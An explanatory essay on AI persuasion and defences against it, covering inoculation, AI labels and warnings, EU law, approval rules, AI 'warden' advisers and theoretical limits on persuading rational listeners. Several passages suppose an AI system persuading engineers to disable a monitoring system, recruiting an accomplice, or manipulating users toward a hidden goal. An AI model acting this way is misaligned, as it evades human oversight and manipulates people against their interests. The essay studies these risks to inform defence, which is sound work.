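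In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model. According to the model, people gradually learn from a lifetime of advertisements and sales pitches which tactics sellers use and why, and once they recognise a tactic, they interpret the message differently. A traveller who reads that only two rooms are left at this price may hurry to book. If she knows that booking sites show this message all the time, she sees it as a sales tactic rather than evidence that rooms are scarce. Recognising a tactic requires knowing that the speaker wants something and how such speakers usually try to get it, so people may not recognise persuasion when the persuader hides their aim or uses an unfamiliar method.

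Inoculation supplies this knowledge in advance. People see a weakened form of an argument before they face the full version, so that they can prepare a defence. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccination (*From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, 2026). *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of many experiments in which inoculation and advance warnings had effects of 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, that is 9 to 11 points, a little less than a chatbot gains in one conversation.

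Newer versions of inoculation teach people to spot general techniques, such as scapegoating, instead of rebutting particular claims. In one field experiment, researchers bought YouTube advertising slots and showed 90-second lessons to about 5.4 million users. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review of 33 experiments on 37,075 people, which found that inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable content from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. It also describes five studies with less encouraging results, in which people who had learned about emotional manipulation recognised it more often but became better at judging what was true only if the researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy.

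The protection also wears off. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2025 that inoculation by text or video could still work a month later, that games lost their effect sooner, and that reminders made the protection last longer.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from posts and articles. Manipulation may be harder to resist in a conversation, where it is mixed with helpful replies. Poonsiriwong and colleagues told some participants about chatbots' manipulative tactics before they used one. They followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations about as often as those who weren't briefed, but with about 30 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Everyday experience with chatbots doesn't seem to be enough protection either. More than half of the 488 Americans in Smith and colleagues' experiment used AI daily or almost daily, yet participants who received no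 warnings moved 15.3 points, on a 0–100 scale, toward a harmful belief that the chatbot was secretly promoting.

### Warnings and labels

Researchers have also tested short notices that platforms could show users. In 2024, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read an argument about a policy, such as importing medicines. Some saw a label crediting the text to an AI model, some saw one crediting a human expert, and the rest saw no label (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*).

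In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. Another saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to defend a specific position, use facts and evidence, and conceal its purpose.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a more general warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning was that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that a model may then present only one side of an issue. Some participants also learned which side their chatbot would take.

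In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct the economic misconceptions of 2,144 participants. Each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT argued for the economists' position, some participants read that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

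| What participants learned | Study | Change in the persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model wrote the text | Gallegos and colleagues | None detected, on an average effect of 9.7 points |
| They were talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected (13.1 points with the label, 12.6 without) |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Halved, from 12.6 to 6.3 points |
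| People can instruct chatbots to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 48% smaller |
| The chatbot is biased against their party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% smaller |

The labels probably failed in conversation because they added nothing. In every group of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% to 99% of participants said that they had talked to an AI, including those who had seen no label. What they didn't know was that the AI wanted to change their minds, and the notices that reduced persuasion all gave them a reason to suspect it of slanting what it said. This fits the persuasion knowledge model. (The warning in the bookshop experiment also disclosed a motive and had at most a modest effect, perhaps because shoppers had no opinion to defend.)

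People may even lower their guard when they know the speaker is a machine. Tormala and Lu found that people were more open to opposing messages when they thought an AI had written them, because they saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading, according to Stanford (2025). *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Participants believed they were talking to either a chatbot or another person, but a language model wrote every reply. They argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to a chatbot.

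Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and don't expect to change a machine's. Arguing also makes people think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. Participants who were told that the AI could be persuaded, or were asked to try to persuade it, argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer, which may be why Gallegos and colleagues' labels made no difference. Other results conflict with Tomaino's. In Boissin and colleagues' conspiracy dialogues and Chen and colleagues' tuition experiment, it made no difference whether participants thought they were talking to a person or a machine.

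The warnings seem to work partly by getting people to argue again. Participants who had seen the chatbot's instructions stayed in the conversation but reported more counterarguing, and those who had read that ChatGPT was biased against their party wrote more and disputed more of what it said.

Such warnings will probably help less in practice, for several reasons. Orchinik and Rand's 48% is an average of percentage reductions, and the warning reduced the shift by only about 2 points on a 0–100 scale. All these experiments measured opinions straight after one conversation, so nobody knows how long the protection lasts. People also get used to repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slows this down. Disclosing a chatbot's instructions requires an honest operator. A fraudster would not disclose them, and an AI system with its own aims would have no such instructions to show.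 The general warning doesn't depend on the persuader's cooperation, and Orchinik and Rand found no sign that naming the chatbot's side made it work better.

### Distrusting good advice

DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to be truthful, so their warning made people less receptive to accurate information. In the control group, 34% of participants gave up their misconception completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest message about bias. A politician who wants supporters to ignore inconvenient facts can spread the same message about any AI system, whether or not it is biased.

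Suspicion can also spread to AI in general. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest message slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots, by 0.1 standard deviations, and made people less willing to use AI to challenge their own opinions. Orchinik and Rand's warning had no detectable effect on trust in AI.

Ideally, people would reject false claims and keep true ones, but they have little chance to do so during a conversation. The most persuasive set-up in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven were inaccurate. Misleading statements that are literally true are harder still to identify. When Jones and colleagues had people and AI models classify the tactics in their transcripts, the judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. People who can't tell which claims to reject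 can only adjust how much they trust the speaker, which affects good and bad advice alike.

### Reputation and law

A campaign that uses AI to persuade people also risks its reputation. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, 3,600 people imagined a campaign contacting them. When a chatbot made the contact, they found it a little more than half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale and thought about half a point worse of the organisation, but they were no less willing to take part. The penalty could therefore deter a party or charity that has a reputation to protect, but it doesn't directly reduce reach, and it doesn't affect anonymous persuaders.

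The European Union has the most developed law on AI manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only when they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that tricks people out of their savings would meet this test. The bookshop chatbot probably wouldn't, because choosing the wrong novel does little harm. A chatbot that changes votes with selective but accurate facts probably wouldn't either.

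Since August 2026, Article 50 of the same law has required providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI. That disclosure had no effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. They suggest borrowing from a separate EU regulation on political advertising, which makes advertisers name the sponsor and explain how they chose their targets. They also want any disclosure of a chatbot's purpose to be binding and open to audit.

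AI companies have moved in different directions on persuasion. OpenAI's first framework for handling severe risks, published in 2023, listed persuasion among four types of dangerous capability to track. The company dropped it from the list in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework as a capability that could require extra safeguards. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced models, which both companies signed, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks signatories must assess.

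Laws and company rules work best on identifiable firms that want to obey them. They do much less to restrain a criminal who runs a freely downloadable model, or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

### Rules that don't depend on judgement

Organisations can also limit the effect of persuading an employee. Many already require two people to approve a large payment, or require staff to confirm a change of bank details by calling a number they already have.

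Suppose five engineers can each disable a company's monitoring system, and each is 13% likely to agree to an AI system's request to do so. If they decide independently, the AI has an even chance of persuading at least one. If the company requires any two of them to act together, the AI's chance of success falls to about 13%. But the engineers may not decide independently. The first one persuaded could recruit a second, and a colleague's request carries more weight than a stranger's, just as the Mormon missionaries had more success with people they met through friends.

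Checks also need a channel that the persuader can't imitate. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. A visit to a colleague's desk would have been harder to fake. But such checks are slow, so organisations reserve them for acts they already know are dangerous, and an agent can look for a useful act that nobody thought to protect.

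Platforms could also limit the speed and length of campaign chatbots' replies. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write short replies at human speed. But people who use an assistant for work want fast, full answers.

### AI advisers that argue back

Another AI system can check 22 claims in a few minutes, which people may not be able to do. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", an AI adviser that reads the conversation as it happens and privately warns the user but can't block anything. In their experiment, 120 people each made four decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with help from an AI system that had a hidden goal in two of them.

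People made the choice that the manipulative system wanted 65% of the time without a warden and 30% of the time with one. Some would have made that choice anyway, so the 65% figure overstates the system's influence, but the 35-point drop comes from a randomized comparison. The warden also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right choice with an honest system. In the hiring task, for instance, it often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering.

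Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common manipulation is. In 100 manipulative conversations the warden prevents about 35 bad decisions, and in 100 honest ones it spoils about 9 good ones. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least 1 conversation in 5 is manipulative. If a manipulated decision is ten times as harmful, 1 in 40 is enough. A warden therefore makes more sense for money transfers and passwords than for everyday questions. The calculation probably overstates the harm in honest conversations, because some of the people who refused an honest system's request for access to their files offered it only the files it needed, which is a sensible precaution.

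Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a browser assistant that warns users when a classifier detects a manipulative reply. The warnings reduced the share of slanted recommendations that people followed from 72% to 54%. When the tool also made people write a response to each warning, the share was 63%, which was not reliably different from either figure. Participants who saw the warnings resisted more without reporting more awareness of manipulation, and 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative reply. Resisting a tactic may therefore depend less on recognising it than the persuasion knowledge model implies.

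Smith and colleagues got the largest effect with an interface that labelled each manipulative reply, highlighted the wording and explained the chatbot's possible aim. People who used it moved 3.3 points toward the harmful belief, 78% less than the 15.3 points of those without it. But the interface identified manipulation by reading the plan that the chatbot wrote before each reply, which a real manipulator would not share. When the team tried to detect manipulation from the conversation alone, two human judges agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with them.

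### Can the defence keep up?

In simulations where AI models played all the parts, manipulative systems reached their goals 34.7% of the time with no adviser (or "warden"), 13.5% with a warden much weaker than the manipulator, and 10.8% with one of equal strength. If people respond the same way, a much weaker warden would provide most of the protection that an equally strong one does. However, Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single model accurately predicted how their human participants behaved.

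The experiments also favoured the defence, because the manipulator never saw the warden's messages and so could not adapt to them. A real attacker could practise against a popular adviser for weeks before approaching anyone, and could truthfully tell its target early on that security tools raise many false alarms. The adviser may never have seen the tactics it faces. Nobody has published a test of a warden against a manipulator trained to beat it.

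The adviser also influences people. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, and whoever supplies such a tool decides what it treats as manipulation. If one company runs both the assistant and the adviser, the same flaw or hidden aim could affect both. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a freely downloadable model partly so that an independent group could run the tool, and so that users could eventually run it on their own computers without sending private conversations to another company.

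Protection is also likely to be uneven. A bank can install advisers for its staff, but a lonely person who talks to a companion app may not want one, and the app's owner has little reason to offer one. Uneven protection matters less in elections, where protecting most voters removes most of the effect, than when an agent needs only one accomplice. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would agree to help, and a perfect adviser protects 90% of the population. The agent can still find its accomplice among the other 10%, but for the same chance of success it has to approach 50,000 people instead of 5,000, which also means about ten times as many reports to the authorities.

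## Is there an upper bound on persuasion in principle?

Experiments measure the persuaders and defences that exist today, so working out how much further a better persuader could go partly requires theory. Economists have derived an exact limit for one kind of listener. Whether that limit rules out superhuman persuasion depends on how the term is defined.

### What superhuman persuasion could mean

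Persuading better than the best humans under the same conditions is a modest standard, and AI systems have already outperformed expert debaters and canvassers in text chats. People who fear or dismiss "superpersuasion" often mean something much stronger.

| What the persuader can do | Closest human precedent |
|---|---|
| Win people over to a cause for life | Founders of religions and political movements, with some of the people they met |
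| Do this with millions at once, fitting the approach to each | None, since leaders give large crowds the same speech |
| Get most people to do things they would normally refuse outright | Rare cases such as Jonestown, after years of preparation and with armed guards |
| Make anyone do anything, using only words or sounds | None |

Charismatic leaders may owe their influence more to circumstances than to skill. Few have risen to power repeatedly in different countries. Rasputin's hold over the Russian royal family depended largely on their belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son, so a machine that copied his manner perfectly might have no influence over parents whose child was healthy.

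Scott Alexander and AI Futures Project think the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that the limit on persuasion is the most extreme case yet observed. This doesn't settle whether the real limit is slightly or enormously higher.

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence could write ten words that would make him kill himself. One argument against his view is that the brain is a physical system. Every action a person can perform results from some brain state, so perhaps some sequence of words would produce that state. In a similar way, researchers can already make an artificial neural network mislabel an image by altering the image slightly. But they usually need a copy of the network or thousands of attempts on the same one. Nobody has a copy of a living brain, and a person's reactions would change over thousands of attempts.

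People also disagree about whether a chatbot that feeds a user's delusion has persuaded him. Under the broad definition, it has if the conversation changed his beliefs. But books and radio broadcasts have also set off delusions in vulnerable people, so triggering one doesn't require superhuman persuasive ability. Social leverage depends on whether the speaker can choose which belief the listener adopts. An agent that wants a password gains nothing if the user instead becomes convinced that his relatives are spying on him.

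### A limit for rational listeners

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analysed a listener who reasons perfectly and knows that the speaker is trying to manipulate her. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The average of the beliefs she might hold after the message, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must therefore equal her belief before it. If she expected the message to make her more confident on average, she would already have reason to be more confident.

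Suppose she starts with belief *p* that a claim is true, and will act only if her belief reaches a higher level *t*. Each time she acts, her belief is at least *t*. The rest of the time it is at least zero. So

*p* = average belief afterwards ≥ chance of acting × *t*

and therefore

chance of acting ≤ *p* ÷ *t*

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which investigation to run, but must by law report the full result. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100.

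The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so an incriminating result makes her exactly 50% sure of guilt, and she convicts all 60. This 60% conviction rate is the most the formula allows, since 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

The limit is much tighter when the claim is implausible and the act is dangerous. Suppose that a technician will switch off a safety system only if he is 90% sure that a caller's emergency is real, and that he starts out 1% sure. No message can get him to act more than 1.1% of the time. Out of 10,000 such calls, 100 are genuine, and the best possible persuader could get him to act on those and on about 11 of the 9,900 false ones.

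| Belief beforehand | Belief needed to act | Highest chance of acting | Highest chance if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 50% | 90% | 56% | 11% |
| 1% | 90% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% | 49% |

The last row could describe someone who opens a link if she thinks there is even a 2% chance that a parcel is waiting for her. Good reasoning gives little protection when an act seems to have so little downside that a slim chance of benefit justifies it.

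The limit of *p* ÷ *t* does not depend on the speaker's intelligence, so a cleverer speaker can get closer to it but cannot exceed it. Sending more messages doesn't raise the limit either, because for a rational listener a series of messages is equivalent to a single longer one, as *Targeting in Quantum Persuasion Problem* (Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky, 2018) explains. The best strategy also leaves the judge only just convinced when she convicts, so a little evidence for acquittal would change her mind.

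The formula sets no limit on bribes or threats, because Kamenica and Gentzkow do not let the speaker pay the listener or otherwise change what she gains from each choice. The average is also the listener's own forecast, which the true rate can exceed. If 20% of the technician's callers really have an emergency, and they can prove it, he will act on at least 20% of calls. He is right to do so, but a speaker who knows more than the listener can use this by looking for surprising claims that are true.

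People can behave much as the theory predicts when the rules are clear, though in ordinary life listeners seldom know the rules. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders, like the prosecutor, chose a noisy source of information and receivers followed its advice.

### Trusting evidence that the speaker can fake

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the speaker cannot distort or hide the result of the investigation, and the judge knows exactly how the speaker designed it. Suppose instead that the technician believes every genuine caller knows the ticket number, the name of the engineer on duty and the time of the last failure, and that only 1 impostor in 1,000 does. A caller who knows all three makes him 91% sure that the call is genuine, so he acts. He expects this to happen on about 1.1% of calls. An AI system that has read the company's stolen emails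 will know all three every time, so it will always succeed.

Intelligence matters because the speaker needs to find out which evidence the listener trusts and then produce it. New technology can also suddenly make a reasonable rule of thumb dangerous, as happened to the Arup employee who trusted familiar faces on a video call.

Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories show the same weakness. An AI system that could invent evidence moved undecided people about as far toward a theory when arguing for it as away from it when arguing against it. The two shifts nearly cancel out, as they should for listeners who don't know which side they will hear. But a rational listener who knew that the researchers had chosen the side and let the AI make things up would hardly have moved at all. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions, its effect halved, which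 suggests that knowing the speaker's strategy restores some of the protection.

A speaker can even supply the listener's estimate of the speaker's honesty. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had AI persuaders describe their own honesty during the conversation. For example, a car seller might say that if the car were bad, he would lie about it 80% of the time. A buyer who thinks the car has an even chance of being good, and who believes this claim, becomes 56% sure when the seller calls it good. If the seller would in fact praise any car, the buyer should have stayed at 50%.

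In He and colleagues' tests, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 persuaded other AI models 98% of the time when it spelled out such calculations, compared with 58% when it used ordinary conversational appeals. The listeners were mainly AI models, which may accept calculations more readily than people do.

### Accepting someone else's explanation

Speakers often add no new facts and only explain ones the listener already knows. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, assume that a listener adopts whichever explanation makes those facts most likely, given her prior beliefs.

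In their example, an investor called Pat thinks that 20% of investment funds are good, and he will invest in a fund only if he is at least 50% sure it is good. He believes that good funds have high returns in 75% of years and bad ones in 25%. So he thinks a fund that had high returns last year is 43% likely to be good, and he doesn't invest in it. Under these beliefs, a randomly chosen fund had a 35% chance of high returns last year.

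His broker says that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them slightly less than 19% of the time. This explains last year's result as well as Pat's own view does, and it makes him 57% sure that the fund is good, so he invests. The broker could not have claimed that only good funds have high returns, because that would make the chance of high returns just 20%, and Pat would find his own explanation better.

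Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that the speaker can raise belief in a claim at most to

belief beforehand ÷ how likely the facts were under the listener's own explanation

For Pat this is 20% ÷ 35%, or 57%. The speaker can therefore succeed whenever the listener's own explanation gave the facts a probability of *p* ÷ *t* or less, and never otherwise. This is the same ratio that limited how often a rational listener acts.

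Surprising facts are easy to find, because almost any long record is improbable in its details. Suppose a man remembers ten odd incidents at work, each of which had an even chance of happening, so the chance of that exact series was 1 in 1,024. He thought there was a 1% chance that a colleague was plotting against him. Someone then tells him that such a plot would have produced exactly these incidents, and that nothing else could have. Under this explanation, the incidents were as likely as the plot itself, which is 1%, or about ten times their chance under coincidence. If he judges explanations only by how well they fit, his belief in the plot goes from 1% to certainty.

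More facts usually protect a rational listener, but ambiguous facts make it easier for a speaker to persuade people by offering his own interpretation. Facts that allow only one reading still limit what he can do. Real people are probably harder to persuade this way than the listeners in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, who never think of an explanation themselves and ignore the speaker's motives. However, Schwartzstein and Sunderam found that their main results held even when listeners required a biased speaker's explanation to fit the facts better.

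A speaker who offers several explanations in advance can break the rule that beliefs must average out. Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, gives the example of a politician who tells voters before an election that the system is fair and also that his enemies may rig it. Suppose a voter is 60% sure that he is the people's real choice. She hears two accounts of how the official result relates to the truth:

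- If the election is fair, the result is right 90% of the time.
- If it is rigged, the officials announce his defeat 80% of the time when he has really won, and 50% of the time when he has lost.

If the officials announce his victory, the fair account fits better and her belief rises to 93%. If they announce his defeat, the rigged account fits better and her belief also rises, to 71%. Aina proves that when there are only two possibilities and the listener starts at 50–50, the speaker can make her believe anything, whatever she later observes. Some limits remain for listeners with stronger initial views.

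### Minds that change when someone asks a question

All these models assume that the listener has a definite opinion before the speaker starts. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky drop this assumption. They use the mathematics of quantum mechanics because it can describe a mind in which considering one question disturbs the answer to another. They do not claim that the brain is a quantum device.

In one example, a member of parliament intends to vote for emergency powers because she thinks the terrorist threat is severe. An activist who wants her to vote against them gets her talking about the European Union's rules on cucumbers, and when they return to the emergency law, she is less convinced. In the model behind this example, a speaker who knows her initial state of mind can bring her to a chosen belief with a probability of at least 1 in *n* using only two questions, where *n* is the number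 of distinct positions her mind could take. With unlimited questions, he can bring her to any belief.

This model uses an invented story, so it doesn't show how often the trick would work on real legislators. It does reveal a gap in the rational limit, which restricts changes in people's beliefs but not in what they want. A person whose preferences depend on how someone describes the options, or on what she has just agreed to, may accept a series of small steps that lead to an outcome she would have refused if offered it at the start. Barker's Amy, who signed up for yoga and ended up taking part in an attempted hijacking, may be an example.

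### How hard it is to find the best argument

Even when a winning argument exists, it can be hard to find, because facts can change each other's meaning. A suspect's fingerprints on a kitchen knife look damning until the jury hears that he is the cook, and damning again if the jury learns that the kitchen had been closed for a month. A speaker may therefore have to consider combinations of facts rather than judge each one separately. There are more than a billion possible selections from 30 true facts, and about 10³⁰ from 100.

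Wojtowicz (2024) proved in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* that choosing which facts to present in order to push a listener's belief above a given level is NP-complete. It is quick to check a proposed selection, but nobody knows a quick method for finding one in every case, and such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems. The proof shows how to turn any instance of a known hard puzzle into a persuasion problem. The puzzle is to pick sets from a collection so that every item appears in exactly one of them.

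The result puts some limit on what intelligence can achieve, since even a superintelligence may be unable to find the best selection from 100 interdependent facts. But a persuader rarely needs the best selection. It may be enough to search more widely than any human lawyer, and a listener is at a disadvantage if finding the counterargument would take the same search. Wojtowicz uses this asymmetry to explain why people accept arguments from others that they could, in principle, have worked out themselves from public information.

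The theorem also describes the hardest cases, and many real cases are easy. If each fact is a separate test result and the speaker wants the average to look high, he only has to report the highest results.

### Rival persuaders

Now suppose that the defence can also run an investigation. After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge would convict 60 defendants. She is exactly 50% sure that each of them is guilty, and half of them are innocent. If the defence's investigation identifies the innocent ones, the judge acquits them, and the defence loses nothing because she would have convicted the other 30 anyway. Convictions fall from 60 to 30, the same number as if the judge had known who was guilty.

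Rivals don't always help this much. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) found that competition tends to reveal more information when every speaker can investigate whatever he likes. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), they showed that competition can generally reveal more or less information, depending on the kinds of evidence each speaker can produce. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) analyses rivals who pitch proposals of uncertain quality to the same customer, and finds that they approach full disclosure as their number grows. In Wu and Ye's experiment, two competing senders revealed more in total than one.

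When rival persuaders offer competing explanations of the same evidence, the listener may learn nothing from it. An explanation that fits the evidence perfectly makes it look inevitable whether or not a defendant is guilty, so it gives the jury no reason to change its view. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that when all the evidence is open to interpretation, a jury that hears both sides decides as it would have without any evidence. They suggest this may explain why people's beliefs seem stubborn in general yet move a lot in response to a single persuader.

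Competition therefore protects people from one-sided persuasion, but it can also prevent the truth from correcting their mistakes. And it may come too late. In one version of the model, a prosecutor who speaks first can frame the evidence so convincingly that nothing the defence says afterwards will win an acquittal. An assistant that people consult as soon as something happens would often speak first.

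### Vigilance against human speakers

The rational limit protects people only to the extent that they can judge claims and speakers. In the 2010 paper *Epistemic Vigilance*, the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and several colleagues argued that people evolved this ability. They reasoned that language would not have lasted if it had mainly let speakers exploit listeners, since people who ignored what others said would have done better. On their account, people compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well.

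In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier argues that most attempts at mass persuasion fail because people check what they are told, and that people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad. He also thinks that when people cannot use their more sophisticated checks, they fall back on their existing beliefs and become harder to persuade, which is the opposite of what the brainwashing theory predicts. His account fits the evidence on campaigns and on prisoners in China well.

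One reply is that vigilance evolved against human speakers. Bengio and colleagues accept that people have some defences against manipulation by other humans, but think a superintelligent AI could find strategies that people are unprepared for, as AI systems did in the board game Go. Some of the usual signs of good faith are already unreliable. A long, considered reply used to show that someone had made an effort for you, but a chatbot can write one in seconds. Vigilance also depends on learning who has been wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who got no feedback trusted a consistently wrong adviser about as much as a consistently right one.

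Mercier's account answers part of this. A listener who isn't convinced by an unfamiliar tactic keeps her old beliefs, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't help the speaker. The bigger danger is a speaker who passes the familiar checks better than an honest person would, by sounding informed, agreeing with the listener on most things and never losing patience.

### The cat and the child

Cegłowski compared an AI system to Stephen Hawking trying to talk his cat into its carrier. Bengio and colleagues compare such a system to an intelligent adult who convinces a child to act against the child's own interests. The adult knows more, reasons better, understands psychology better and may be willing to ignore ethical limits. Unlike a cat, a child understands what the adult says, so the adult can give the child false beliefs.

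The comparison exaggerates in some ways. Children tend to trust adults, who also control their food, money and movements. An adult who doubts an AI system can close the laptop, ask a friend or wait a week. Children can also resist persuasion, and parents often can't talk a two-year-old into putting on shoes despite being far more capable.

A toddler or a cat can refuse an adult because it doesn't want to do something, and the adult's superior intelligence helps little with that. But a stranger can get a child into a car by saying that its mother sent him, because the child wants to go to its mother and cannot check the story. If adults are in the same position with a much more intelligent system, their wants may stay fairly stable, but the system may easily manipulate their beliefs about what will satisfy those wants. They would be most exposed on matters they cannot check.

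### Whether a model could practise enough

A persuader might approach the limit by reasoning alone, since the models that beat expert humans had no special training in persuasion. But most skills also need practice with feedback. Language models learn about people mainly from text, which is better training for predicting what people say than for knowing what will change their minds.

Simulated listeners are easier to train against than people. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model to persuade another AI model, rewarding it for successful attempts. The small model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its gains carried over to other AI listeners. As a check on the simulation, 45 people read transcripts and judged whether the simulated listener had reacted reasonably. Nobody tested whether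 the trained model had become better at persuading people, and it could have learned to exploit quirks that only AI listeners have.

Companies with popular chatbots could learn what persuades real people by comparing styles of argument in their users' conversations. By the earlier estimate for a companion app, detecting a 4-point difference between two styles takes about 250 conversations in each, so detecting a 1-point difference would take about 4,000 in each. If 1 in 1,000 of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users discussed a particular policy, the company could run 100 of these larger comparisons every week. It would need to know how far each user's opinion had moved, but would probably have to rely on rougher signs, such as users saying they were convinced or buying what the chatbot recommended.

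An agent practising this way would learn what changes opinions and purchases within one conversation, but much less about what leads people to take rare actions with serious consequences. If it were learning to persuade engineers to disable a monitoring system, it would have few engineers to practise on, and they might report each failed attempt. It could practise on harmless requests, but nobody knows how far that skill would carry over to acts that people know are dangerous.
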